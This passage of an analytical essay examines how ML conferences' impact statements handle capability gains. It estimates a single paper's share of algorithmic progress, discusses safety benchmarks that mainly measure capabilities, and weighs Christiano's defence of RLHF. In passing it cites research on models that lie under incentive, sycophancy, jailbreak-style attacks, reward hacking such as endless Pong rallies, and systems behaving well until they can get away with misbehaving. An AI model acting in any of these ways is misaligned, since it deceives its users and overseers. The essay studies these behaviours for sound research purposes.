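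Two papers from May 2026 show how authors use this freedom. *Achieving Directional-Stationarity from a Single Random Direction Step* (2026) has "N/A" for broader impacts, on the grounds that it is "foundational optimization theory" without a direct route to deployment, though its authors say they can add a discussion if the venue requires one. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) also has "N/A", which NeurIPS defines as no societal impact. Yet its authors write that the work could give practitioners a cheaper way to understand their training runs as computing budgets grow. They evidently saw that it could help people train larger models, and considered this purely good. Both answers are reasonable under the rules, and either paper's effects may be tiny.

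The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the field's largest conferences, has a similar clause. In its *Research Ethics*, ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods. It accepts that some risks may fall outside a paper's scope, particularly when people apply general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways", and does not require authors to address these comprehensively. The clause dates back at least to the 2025 rules, where it appears in ICML's *Publication Ethics*.

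Read literally, this does not excuse anyone from mentioning a capability gain. If a method makes training cheaper, it is foreseeable, and not speculative, that developers will use it to train better models. ICML, however, does have an exemption that covers such gains. It requires an impact statement in every paper, outside the page limit, as NeurIPS did in 2020, but says that authors need no substantial discussion where the implications are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". Authors can therefore leave out a general capability gain because it is well known, just as they can leave out a remote effect because it was unforeseeable.

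For such cases ICML supplies a statement that authors may copy word for word. It says that the paper "presents work whose goal is to advance the field of machine learning" and that the work has many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether their paper needs more, and warns them that the statement will be apparent if someone later flags the paper for ethics review. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many authors use this text, so we can't tell whether it is the normal answer or a fallback for theorists.

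Jessica Hullman (2024), a computer scientist who worked on two of the studies of NeurIPS statements, found the text slightly amusing because it sounded like what authors would think anyway. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* argues that authors have little incentive to be frank and little training for the task. Hullman sees a contradiction in telling researchers that consequences are hard to foresee and then expecting people who have never considered them to describe them well. She suggests moving the discussion into the related work section, where authors would cite existing criticism instead of inventing their own.

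One reader objected in the comments that this would lead authors to copy the same few citations, however poor the cited work was. That seems likely, given how authors treat other compulsory text. For general capability gains, though, a shared reference might still be better than what authors write now. The argument about faster progress is much the same for every training method, so a single careful analysis could serve hundreds of papers. Authors would then only need to add what is specific to their method, such as how much computing it saves.

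### Authors write about what the form mentions

Research on music generation offers a comparison because its conferences use different rules. In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) reviewed the statements from two of these conferences. The International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR) offered authors an optional extra page in 2024, and 37 of 133 papers used it. Six of the 37 only reported that an ethics board had approved the study, and two did not discuss ethical effects. The remaining 29, or 22 per cent of all the papers, discussed the work's possible effects. Thirteen of them mentioned copyright, and eight mentioned artists losing their jobs.

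The conference on New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME) made the statement compulsory, and 49 of the 50 papers on AI from 2024 and 2025 had one. But its instructions mention funding, conflicts of interest and the consent of participants, and most authors wrote a paragraph on little else.

When a statement is compulsory, almost everyone writes something, and what they write depends largely on the instructions. The NeurIPS and ICML exemptions therefore matter more than their few lines suggest. If most authors write only about what a form mentions, hardly any will bring up an effect they are told they can skip.

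Barnett and colleagues also looked at 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen had an ethics statement, but only two discussed the risk of copyright infringement, the most common concern at ISMIR. Barnett and colleagues suggest that companies may be wary of acknowledging this risk. The evidence for this is weak at best, because the prominent papers differ from the ISMIR papers in other ways, and Barnett and colleagues chose nine of the 25 themselves. It is consistent with Prunkl and colleagues' worry about researchers in companies.

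They urge NeurIPS to reconsider putting the question in "a long and tedious checklist" that does not reach a paper's readers. The complaint about readers is weaker now, because NeurIPS publishes the checklist with the paper, whereas in 2021 authors could leave it out of the published version. EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, has also published authors' checklist answers with their papers since 2025. Readers can therefore see who answered "N/A" and why, and researchers could count these answers across thousands of papers, as Ashurst and colleagues counted the statements of 2020.

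A count of "yes" answers on broader impacts would be hard to interpret, because a "yes" from a paper's authors gives little information if readers cannot agree on whether the paper discusses its impacts. In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers* (Wielinga, 2026), five people filled in the NeurIPS checklist for about 80 published papers. They agreed less on broader impacts than on more concrete questions, partly because authors scatter remarks about society across a paper without a heading.

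### One paper changes nothing

An author may accept that faster AI progress may be harmful, but not mention this on the grounds that a single paper makes no difference. Rough numbers are enough to test this defence. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so a result that takes 600 units of computing today would take about 100 a year from now.

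If 1,000 papers share this gain equally, each of them multiplies efficiency by the same factor, and 1,000 of these factors multiplied together make six. The factor is therefore the thousandth root of six:

6^(1/1000) ≈ 1.0018

Each paper adds about 0.18 per cent, which is a thousandth of a year's progress, or a little under nine hours.

Each of the 1,000 authors can truthfully call their own contribution negligible, because it would be smaller than the noise in any benchmark. But together the 1,000 papers account for the whole sixfold advance, so a reader who added up the individual reports would wrongly conclude that there had been no progress.

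The estimate of sixfold growth is quite uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold and estimates 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the computing needed to match an existing level of capability falls, and includes improvements made after a model's initial training. At threefold growth each paper would add 0.11 per cent, and at sixtyfold 0.41 per cent. The nine hours would be the same at any of these growth rates, because they depend only on how many papers share the gain. With 10,000 papers, each would contribute 53 minutes.

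The assumption of equal shares is certainly false. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists the innovations that developers used in the initial training of Llama 3 and another prominent open model. One is FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out a central step in a transformer. Most papers never appear in such a list. If 50 of the 1,000 papers produced the entire gain, each would be worth about a week and the other 950 would be worth nothing. But authors rarely know in advance which group they will be in, and the average is still nine hours. The invented team has reason to expect more than the average, since an engineer at a large laboratory has already asked for its code.

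The total matters because algorithmic progress accounts for so much of AI progress. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He says Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and that outsiders have typically overestimated the number. If he is right, small improvements in method have increased capabilities more than larger training runs have.

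Academic papers may not have produced most of the yearly gain. Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and large companies have far more of it than universities. They also keep many of their methods secret. If unpublished work accounts for half of the yearly gain, the average for 1,000 papers falls from nine hours to about four and a half.

Nine hours can still matter, though very little for any one paper. A defender might reply that no disaster will depend on whether a model arrives in the morning or the evening, and usually that is true. But suppose a dangerous model and the safeguard against it are both on their way, and harm follows only if the model comes first. If the two would have arrived within nine hours of each other, moving the model forward by nine hours may decide whether the harm happens. Otherwise it makes no difference. The chance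 of this is small, but a small chance of a large harm can matter as much as the certainty of a small one.

The defence has another weakness when a safety researcher uses it, because an average safety paper probably contributes a similarly small share of a year's safety progress. If nine hours of capability progress are too few to mention, then nine hours of safety progress are too few to justify the project. The researcher has to compare the two, and either could be larger even when both are tiny.

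The arithmetic also partly supports the exemption. A thousand paragraphs that each report a gain of 0.18 per cent would waste a lot of time, and rejecting a paper over nine hours would be absurd. A conference is better placed than an author to assess the whole field's effect, because it can look at all of its papers at once. NeurIPS or ICML could estimate each year how much the methods it published had reduced the cost of training. Authors would then have to report only the measured saving from their own method, which many already put in the abstract.

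### Someone else would have found it

A better reply for authors is that the result would have appeared without them. Several machine learning groups often work on the same idea, so a paper may bring its result forward by only a few months.

This can make the estimate much smaller. A paper worth nine hours of progress, if it has no rival, keeps the field nine hours ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If a rival is four months behind, that lead lasts only four months, which averages out to about 35 minutes over five years.

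But authors seldom know that a rival exists, and the result depends heavily on how sure they are that one does. The table gives the average lead over five years, assuming some chance that nobody else would have found the method in that time and that a rival would otherwise have published it after four months.

| Chance that nobody else would have found it | Average lead over five years |
|---|---|
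| 0% | 35 minutes |
| 10% | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 100% | 8 hours 46 minutes |

A 10 per cent chance that no one else would have got the same result more than doubles the estimate. An author who is 90 per cent sure that someone else would have got it may therefore overlook most of the expected effect, which comes from the other 10 per cent. The estimate falls to zero only if someone else would have published at the same moment.

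Even the estimate of 35 minutes may be too low. Other researchers can build on the method during the four months, and some of what they find will still be useful after the date when the rival would have published. The rival also reads the paper, drops the project and starts on something else, so the field gets the rival's next result sooner. If the field is mainly short of researchers, the first paper has in effect freed four months of a competent team's time.

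The reply also causes a problem when many authors use it at once. If two teams are about to publish the same method, each can correctly say that withdrawing would change almost nothing, because the other team would publish. But if both withdrew for that reason, the method would not appear. Each team's contribution is close to zero while their joint contribution is the whole method, so adding up the authors' answers again gives far too small a total. The reply may be a good reason for one team to go ahead, but it is a poor guide to what the field as a whole is doing, and a conference or funder that sets rules for everyone should give it much less weight.

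The reply is also unusually convenient for people who already want to believe it. It can be made for almost any paper, and outsiders can hardly check it because the evidence is in other groups' unpublished work. It also seems to conflict with the rest of the paper, where the same authors tell reviewers that their method is new and important. Both claims can be true if the team was a few months ahead of its rivals, but then the authors should be able to say who the rivals were and how far they had got, so that readers can judge whether four months is a fair guess.

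## Safety papers that report their own effect on capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers whether their work makes AI systems more capable, a question that neither NeurIPS nor ICML asks authors. They ask it in a fifteen-item questionnaire, called an x-risk sheet, that researchers can fill in and add to their papers. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Six of the items concern the balance between safety and general capabilities.

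AI systems become safer in some respects by becoming more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want a safety paper to improve safety by more than ordinary progress would have. They suggest that more cautious researchers should aim for no side effect on capabilities at all.

### The questions on capabilities

Two of the six items require a written answer. Authors explain how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and then name a way it could hasten general capabilities or existential risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the second a devil's advocate question. It may help against motivated reasoning, because authors have to recall facts they would rather not use.

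The other four items are boxes to tick, and no single tick is decisive. Authors tick one if the work advances a task that capabilities researchers usually study, and another if its safety gain comes with gains in other capabilities. A third applies if the work concerns a skill that intelligence or education strongly predicts in people. The broadest box covers general goals, including prediction, reasoning, planning, efficiency, scalability, helpfulness and following clear instructions. NeurIPS authors in 2020 mostly presented efficiency as a benefit, but here it counts against the paper.

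Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for five existing papers, including two of their own. One of these introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the team modified a software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that this "contributes to general capabilities research", but they left the box for general goals empty because other tools already gave similar speedups. This is the argument that someone else would have done it, and it is probably right here. But it means that how authors fill in the sheet can depend on their guess about what would have happened without their work.

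They answered the devil's advocate question with "N/A" in their example for a theoretical paper on why AI agents might seek power. This sets a poor precedent, because the question is meant to make authors examine their work more closely.

### What authors answered

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) developed ways to read and control a language model's internal states, for instance to make the model more honest. In their completed sheet, they argue that the method does not improve general capabilities "in any broad way" because the underlying model is fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour. They suggest a possible drawback is that people may worry less about deception by AI and race harder to build AI.

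The argument from a fixed model is weaker than it looks, because a better way of reading the model's internal states might get better answers from it. The paper's appendix gives prompts for applying the method to PIQA and COPA, two common-sense reasoning tests that other researchers use to measure capabilities. The answer on the sheet mentions no results from such tests, though they would have been useful evidence.

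In *HarmBench*, a standard test of attacks that make models comply with harmful requests, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) concede that tools for such attacks could conceivably improve general capabilities, but think their help against malicious use currently outweighs this. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested models for knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and studied how to remove it. Their case was easier because they could fairly answer that removing knowledge reduces a model's capabilities.

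These three papers come from the same research circle as the questionnaire. Mazeika helped write it and led *HarmBench*, and Zou and colleagues refer to earlier papers by Hendrycks as their own. The answers may be correct, but people who designed a questionnaire know what a good answer looks like.

Authors outside the circle have used it too. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for contradictions in models' answers to questions whose correct answers nobody knows. For example, if a model gives an event a 70 per cent chance and its opposite 50 per cent, at least one forecast must be wrong. They write that they "intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper", and they ticked none of the four boxes. They accept that later work on passing their tests could improve capabilities, but note that this applies to all research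 on evaluation.

Leaving out capability ideas is a stronger step than arguing that they are harmless, but it is hard to do completely. The appendix still contains a very small capability idea, prompts that make forecasts more consistent. GPT-4 strongly contradicted itself about an event and its opposite in 2.9 per cent of cases when a prompt made it consider the opposite question, compared with 12.6 per cent when the prompt was about rephrasing.

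Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) concede most plainly, in *The Expertise Problem*, that their work may advance capabilities. They studied training from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a system's actions and the system learns from their choices. When the algorithm chose the most expert of four simulated teachers instead of a random one, the final reward on a simulated walking task rose from 259 to 890. Their risk analysis says that progress on the expertise problem may "generically improve our capability to train ML models using human ...".

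The researchers could hardly have answered differently, because the reward measures both how well the system learned what its teachers wanted and how well it walks. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend reward in Atari games as an indicator of general capabilities. When the same number is used to measure safety and capability, researchers can't separate the two by answering a question on a form.

### A capabilities score from many benchmarks

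In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, again including Hendrycks, use the title term to mean presenting a gain in capabilities as progress in safety. They have little faith in verbal arguments about which safety work is separate from capabilities. For most of the safety areas they studied, they list plausible arguments on both sides and then check the data.

They began with the results of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, covering mathematics, medical knowledge, common sense and other subjects. They converted each result into a standardised score *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the average model, so that no benchmark dominated because of its scale. A model's capabilities score is a weighted sum:

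capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The weights spread the models' scores as far apart as possible, subject to the squares of the weights adding up to one. Statisticians call the resulting score the first principal component. The proposed alignment fund would use this kind of general axis to choose projects. For the chat models, this score captured 70.8 per cent of the variation across all twelve benchmarks. A small Qwen model scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

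Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and compared the two rankings. Their measure, the Spearman correlation, is 100 per cent if the rankings are identical and −100 per cent if one reverses the other. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
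| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resists automated attacks on its safeguards | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
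| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. So TruthfulQA, often used to study truthfulness, behaves much like another capability test. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capabilities. Their criticism extends to ETHICS, a benchmark developed in work led by their colleague Hendrycks.

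An author who follows the advice to work on calibration can still end up reporting accuracy, depending on the measure used. On questions with right and wrong answers, the Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is 60 per cent confident in its answers and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time is no better calibrated, but its score is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy in chat models, against 20.1 per cent for a measure that isolates the calibration error.

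These correlations describe differences between models, so they do not show what a particular method did. When a correlation is high, a better safety score might come from a more capable model. The figures are also uncertain. A rough calculation that treats the 26 models as independent gives a range of about −6 to 64 per cent for the correlation of 33.2 per cent, and 64 to 92 per cent for the correlation of 82.2 per cent. The broad contrast between benchmarks like ETHICS and benchmarks like Sycophancy is reliable, but the figures are too imprecise to rank neighbouring rows.

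Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a small sample can lead researchers to dismiss a safety measure as a capability test. They measured how often models correctly recognise a harmless record of an AI agent's actions. Among their first nine models, this rate had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but among 20 models the correlation was 0.16.

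In a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. They found that several kinds of safety benchmark, including those for ethics and bias, relate more strongly to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks of the same kind. For example, the accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracks reasoning more closely than it tracks other measures of bias. Companies often report this score as their only bias result for a new model. Ren and colleagues had already criticised developers for using a version of BBQ in this way.

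Other researchers have used the findings to choose or design tests. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the code and data from *Safetywashing* to select nine safety benchmarks. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by giving a model a reason to lie and then asking it about the same claim neutrally. Across 27 models, the amount of computing used in training had a correlation of 87.3 per cent with accuracy and −59.9 per cent with honesty. This supports the advice that truthfulness researchers should work on honesty, although computing is only a proxy for capabilities.

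### Two methods with the same safety gain

Suppose the invented team from the beginning tries both of its options, training one copy of its model to express uncertainty and another to check each step. As a control, it gives a third copy the same amount of extra training on ordinary answers. It then tests all three copies on the same 2,000 questions, 400 from each of five general benchmarks. All the numbers here are invented.

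| | Control | Expressing uncertainty | Checking each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a false statement | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| Average on general benchmarks | 60.0 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Change from control | | +0.3 ± 1.4 | +4.0 ± 1.4 |

The margin of error depends on how often a trained model and the control differ, with one right and the other wrong. If this happens on 10 per cent of the questions, the 95 per cent margin is about

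1.96 × √(0.10 / 2,000) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points.

The uncertainty method made no detectable difference to these five benchmarks, and a gain of more than about 1.7 points is unlikely, but this doesn't show that the method has no effect on capabilities. A report on the checking method has to include its capability gain of roughly 2.6 to 5.4 points along with the safety gain.

The paper on the checking method should also estimate how much safer a more capable model would have been anyway. Suppose that, among existing models, each extra point on the general benchmarks goes with 1.5 fewer false statements per 100 answers. The four-point gain would then account for six of the eight fewer false statements, leaving two that greater capability doesn't explain. For the uncertainty method, the same calculation leaves about seven and a half.

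A small test can easily miss a change in capabilities. With 200 questions instead of 2,000, the margin of error would be more than four points, and the checking method's author could truthfully write that capabilities were "unchanged within error". Authors should say how large a gain their test could have missed.

The choice of baseline matters as much. If extra training alone had raised the control's score to 63, the checking method would account for only one point of its lead over the original model. Comparing the method with the original model would then overstate its side effect, and comparing it with a newer, stronger model could hide the side effect completely.

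Training the same model twice can also give different results, and the margin above does not include this variation. Daniels-Koch and Freedman repeated each experiment five times. Average reward on a pole-balancing task rose from 396 to 756, but single runs varied so much (standard deviations of 338 and 334) that chance could explain the difference. Chance could not explain the difference on the walking task.

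The choice of benchmarks can hide an effect on capabilities even when the author is honest. Say the checking method gained seven points in mathematics, six in coding, five in logical reasoning, and one each in reading and factual recall, for an average of four. An author might reasonably consider reading and recall the most relevant tests for a paper about false statements, and report only those, showing a gain of one point with a margin of 2.2. A benchmark that the control has almost solved would also hide the gain, since a score of 98 can rise by at most two points.

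Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did, so five multiple-choice tests on different subjects may be less varied than they look. The simplest protection is to choose a varied set of benchmarks before training and report the results on all of them.

The safety score should also be checked, because a model that answers every question with "I am not sure" makes no false statements. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether an AI agent's actions were unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. A paper on the uncertainty method should therefore report how many questions the model still answers.

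Ren and colleagues think relying on authors to hold the model constant in this way is a weak safeguard. They point out that in earlier robustness research, later papers moved away from metrics that controlled for capabilities. They would prefer benchmarks on which a model cannot score higher just by being more capable. That is good advice for benchmark designers, but an author who wants to know the effect of one method still needs to hold the model constant.

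### Effects that appear in other people's models

Even a perfect test of the team's own model cannot measure what others later do with the idea. Another laboratory might use the uncertainty method to choose better training data and get a stronger model, but the team's benchmarks would still show a change of 0.3 points. Safety papers that change no model, such as some interpretability studies, have nothing to compare, but other researchers may still use their findings to design a better model.

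The Jiminy Cricket project sped up text generation, which is a small, real example of a safety project affecting capabilities. An accuracy benchmark would have missed this effect because faster generation does not improve any answer. Authors can measure some effects of this kind by reporting how much time and computing their method saves. They can only forecast whether others will adopt the method, and the devil's advocate question is more useful for that than another benchmark.

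### Whether safety work needs capability gains

Some researchers object that they cannot study certain long-term safety problems without first advancing capabilities such as reasoning. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems need no such advance, while capabilities research is not neglected. They add that safety researchers can let others improve the models and then study the results. They also reject the argument that a team with good motives should race ahead of its competitors, because they doubt it could reliably keep a large lead.

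If others will soon provide the capabilities anyway, a researcher has a good reason to choose another project, but also less reason to worry about side effects, because a safety team that provides some of those capabilities changes little. Hendrycks and Mazeika could answer that even a small side effect is not worth having when waiting does no harm. But waiting is harmful if a safety problem can only be studied in stronger models and has to be solved soon after they arrive.

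In practice, a safety method may also need to bring some capability gain for developers to use it at all. On another item of Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheet, authors tick a box if their approach trades off strongly against capabilities or economic value, because competition may then keep developers from using it. For example, adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool, but it lowers their ordinary accuracy and makes training considerably more expensive. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that most image classifiers in real use are trained without it. Developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves their product, and the dispute over training from human feedback is largely about such a method.

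Ren and colleagues would reply that a safety property that improves with capabilities will probably improve without help from safety researchers, who should work on problems that persist or get worse, such as sycophancy. This argument is convincing for factual accuracy, but it is riskier for a property that matters most in systems far stronger than any tested so far, because a correlation among the chat models of 2024 is weak evidence about how those systems will behave.

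## Training from human feedback, judged by its authors in hindsight

Developers often know what they want from an AI system but cannot write it down as a formula. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and training makes those that earn a high score, called the reward, more likely. A video game has a built-in score, but nobody has a good formula for a clean table, and a robot trained on a rough one could score well by hiding the crumbs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices instead of a formula. People compare the system's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the system is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF's developers regarded it as alignment research because it lets people convey what they actually want.

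Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the method was practical. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the reward model predicts for the two clips, it expects people to prefer the first with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

When the reward model gives two options equal rewards, it predicts a 50 per cent chance that a person will choose the first. If the first option leads by one point, the chance rises to 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. With 900, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips.

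Training on the learned reward could still produce unintended behavior. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to play Pong without losing or scoring points, which led to endless rallies.

### What the papers said at the time

The 2017 paper has no section on its wider effects, which NeurIPS did not require until three years later. But Christiano and colleagues do write that removing the need for a precise reward would "greatly expand the possible impact" of reinforcement learning, and they call their result a step towards practical applications. They estimate that the feedback for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. So they expected their method to make AI more widely useful, and counted this in its favour. They also hoped it would let powerful systems serve complex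 human values.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. On tasks where the model was supposed to use only the text it was given, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

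The extra training took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that RLHF did more to make the model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. They consider it a better investment than training larger models, at least for their customers' uses.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" presents a cheap way to make models much more useful as a lesson for alignment research, though the result was also valuable to any company that wanted to sell a language model. Its section on broader impacts warns that a model that follows instructions better is also easier to misuse, for instance to write misinformation. The section also discusses high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis, who should control access to models, and whose preferences the training reflects. It does not address whether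 the method would attract investment and speed up AI development. Like the GPT-3 paper, it includes the facts relevant to that question but presents them only as good news.

Ordinary benchmarks would not have alerted the researchers that RLHF could advance capabilities. After RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, but the model still lagged on some tests. An author who compared the model before and after RLHF, as safety researchers recommend, could have reported a slight loss of capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire would have worked better, because it counts helpfulness and following clear instructions as general capabilities.

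### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano led the 2017 paper, helped write the 2022 one and left OpenAI at the start of 2021. He defends his work on the method from 2017 to 2020 in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), which he published in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people to evaluate its actions and train it towards those they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, because people may be unable to judge the consequences of an advanced system's actions, and the system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. He hoped to fix these problems with more elaborate methods, such as having AI systems help the human judges or debate each other in front of them. Those methods also rely on expensive human judgements. Before 2017,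 most researchers he talked to thought training on such judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in refining it.

Christiano therefore thinks RLHF's main benefit is that it makes the next steps possible. Once a basic method has been built, researchers can study how it fails and reuse its parts in more ambitious ones. They also learn how to turn a theoretical proposal into a working system, which he thinks will help even if later proposals are quite different.

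He considers the downside small. He thinks imitation learning, in which a model trains on good example answers, works nearly as well, so RLHF had so far added little commercial value. As it became more valuable, other people would have had more reason to develop it. He also argues that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to capabilities should be small.

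Christiano then estimates his own effect, which hardly any impact statement does. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who most accelerated AI progress, but not among the top ten. He thinks he sped progress up by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is 4.4 days. He calls them wild guesses, but a few days is several times the nine hours estimated earlier for an average paper.

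Christiano thinks delaying RLHF would have gained little in any case. If developers held it back, people would underestimate what AI systems could do, and progress would be more abrupt once they found out. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. Christiano expects effects like this to cancel most of the benefit of going slower. He also thinks RLHF mainly makes systems more useful and adds little to the capabilities that make them dangerous. He compares avoiding RLHF to opposing a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

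The defence has weak points that he partly concedes. If training on human evaluations cannot work for advanced systems at all, most of the benefits disappear. He also admits that he wrongly expected the follow-up methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they actually needed. The case for developing RLHF early was that the next steps could then begin early. If those steps had to wait for larger models, the early start gained less for safety than he had expected, while any acceleration still happened.

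### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

In the LessWrong comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, rejects the claim that RLHF mattered little commercially. He considers RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. He argues that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that it thereby did as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. He also doubts that others would soon have developed RLHF, because no other laboratory focused on capabilities had done so. He excludes Anthropic from this comparison because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

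Christiano replied that the model behind ChatGPT was also more capable than GPT-3, and that OpenAI had trained it for conversation and made it easy for anyone to try. He said people had not noticed how good language models had become and would have found out soon anyway. He thought a chatbot trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

Their estimates came closer once they defined what they were measuring. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was then willing to accept the figure, but he thought it would bring advanced AI forward by only a week or two. Habryka expected a larger effect, partly because he thought this money would go more directly into building advanced AI than most investment does.

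| Estimate by | Cause | Advanced AI arrives earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

RLHF's effect is ChatGPT's effect multiplied by RLHF's share of the credit for ChatGPT. Habryka puts this share at half or more, which gives at least four to eight weeks. A share of a tenth, applied to Christiano's range, would give less than three days. Most of the gap therefore comes from factual questions about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT and how much a given sum of money speeds up research.

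Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, to a baseline trained only on example answers in 73 per cent of comparisons. Contractors who had not helped train the model preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests that it had not merely learned its trainers' tastes. RLHF was clearly better than imitation by this measure, but the comparisons did not measure how many users ChatGPT would have lost without it.

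*What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, rejects Christiano's defence and cites a more dramatic result from the same paper. It says that the model with 1.3 billion parameters beat a much larger model trained on example answers. This seems to be a mistake, because Ouyang and colleagues report that the smaller model beat the original GPT-3, which had no such training. The result shows that the whole procedure worked very well, but it does not separate the effect of RLHF from that of imitation.

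Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* suggested comparing OpenAI's text-davinci-002, trained by imitation, with its text-davinci-003, trained using a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. However, the two models may also have differed in their original training data. Text-davinci-002 had also learned from outputs that human reviewers rated highly, so it had already benefited from a simpler form of human feedback.

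Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023, and someone outside the company guessed that it had been trained without RLHF. Habryka thought it showed that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. Another commenter blamed poor training data, since other models without RLHF did not share some of Bing's faults. This evidence is weak, but it suggests that average quality may be the wrong measure, because a large company may care more about how rarely its chatbot says something disastrous.

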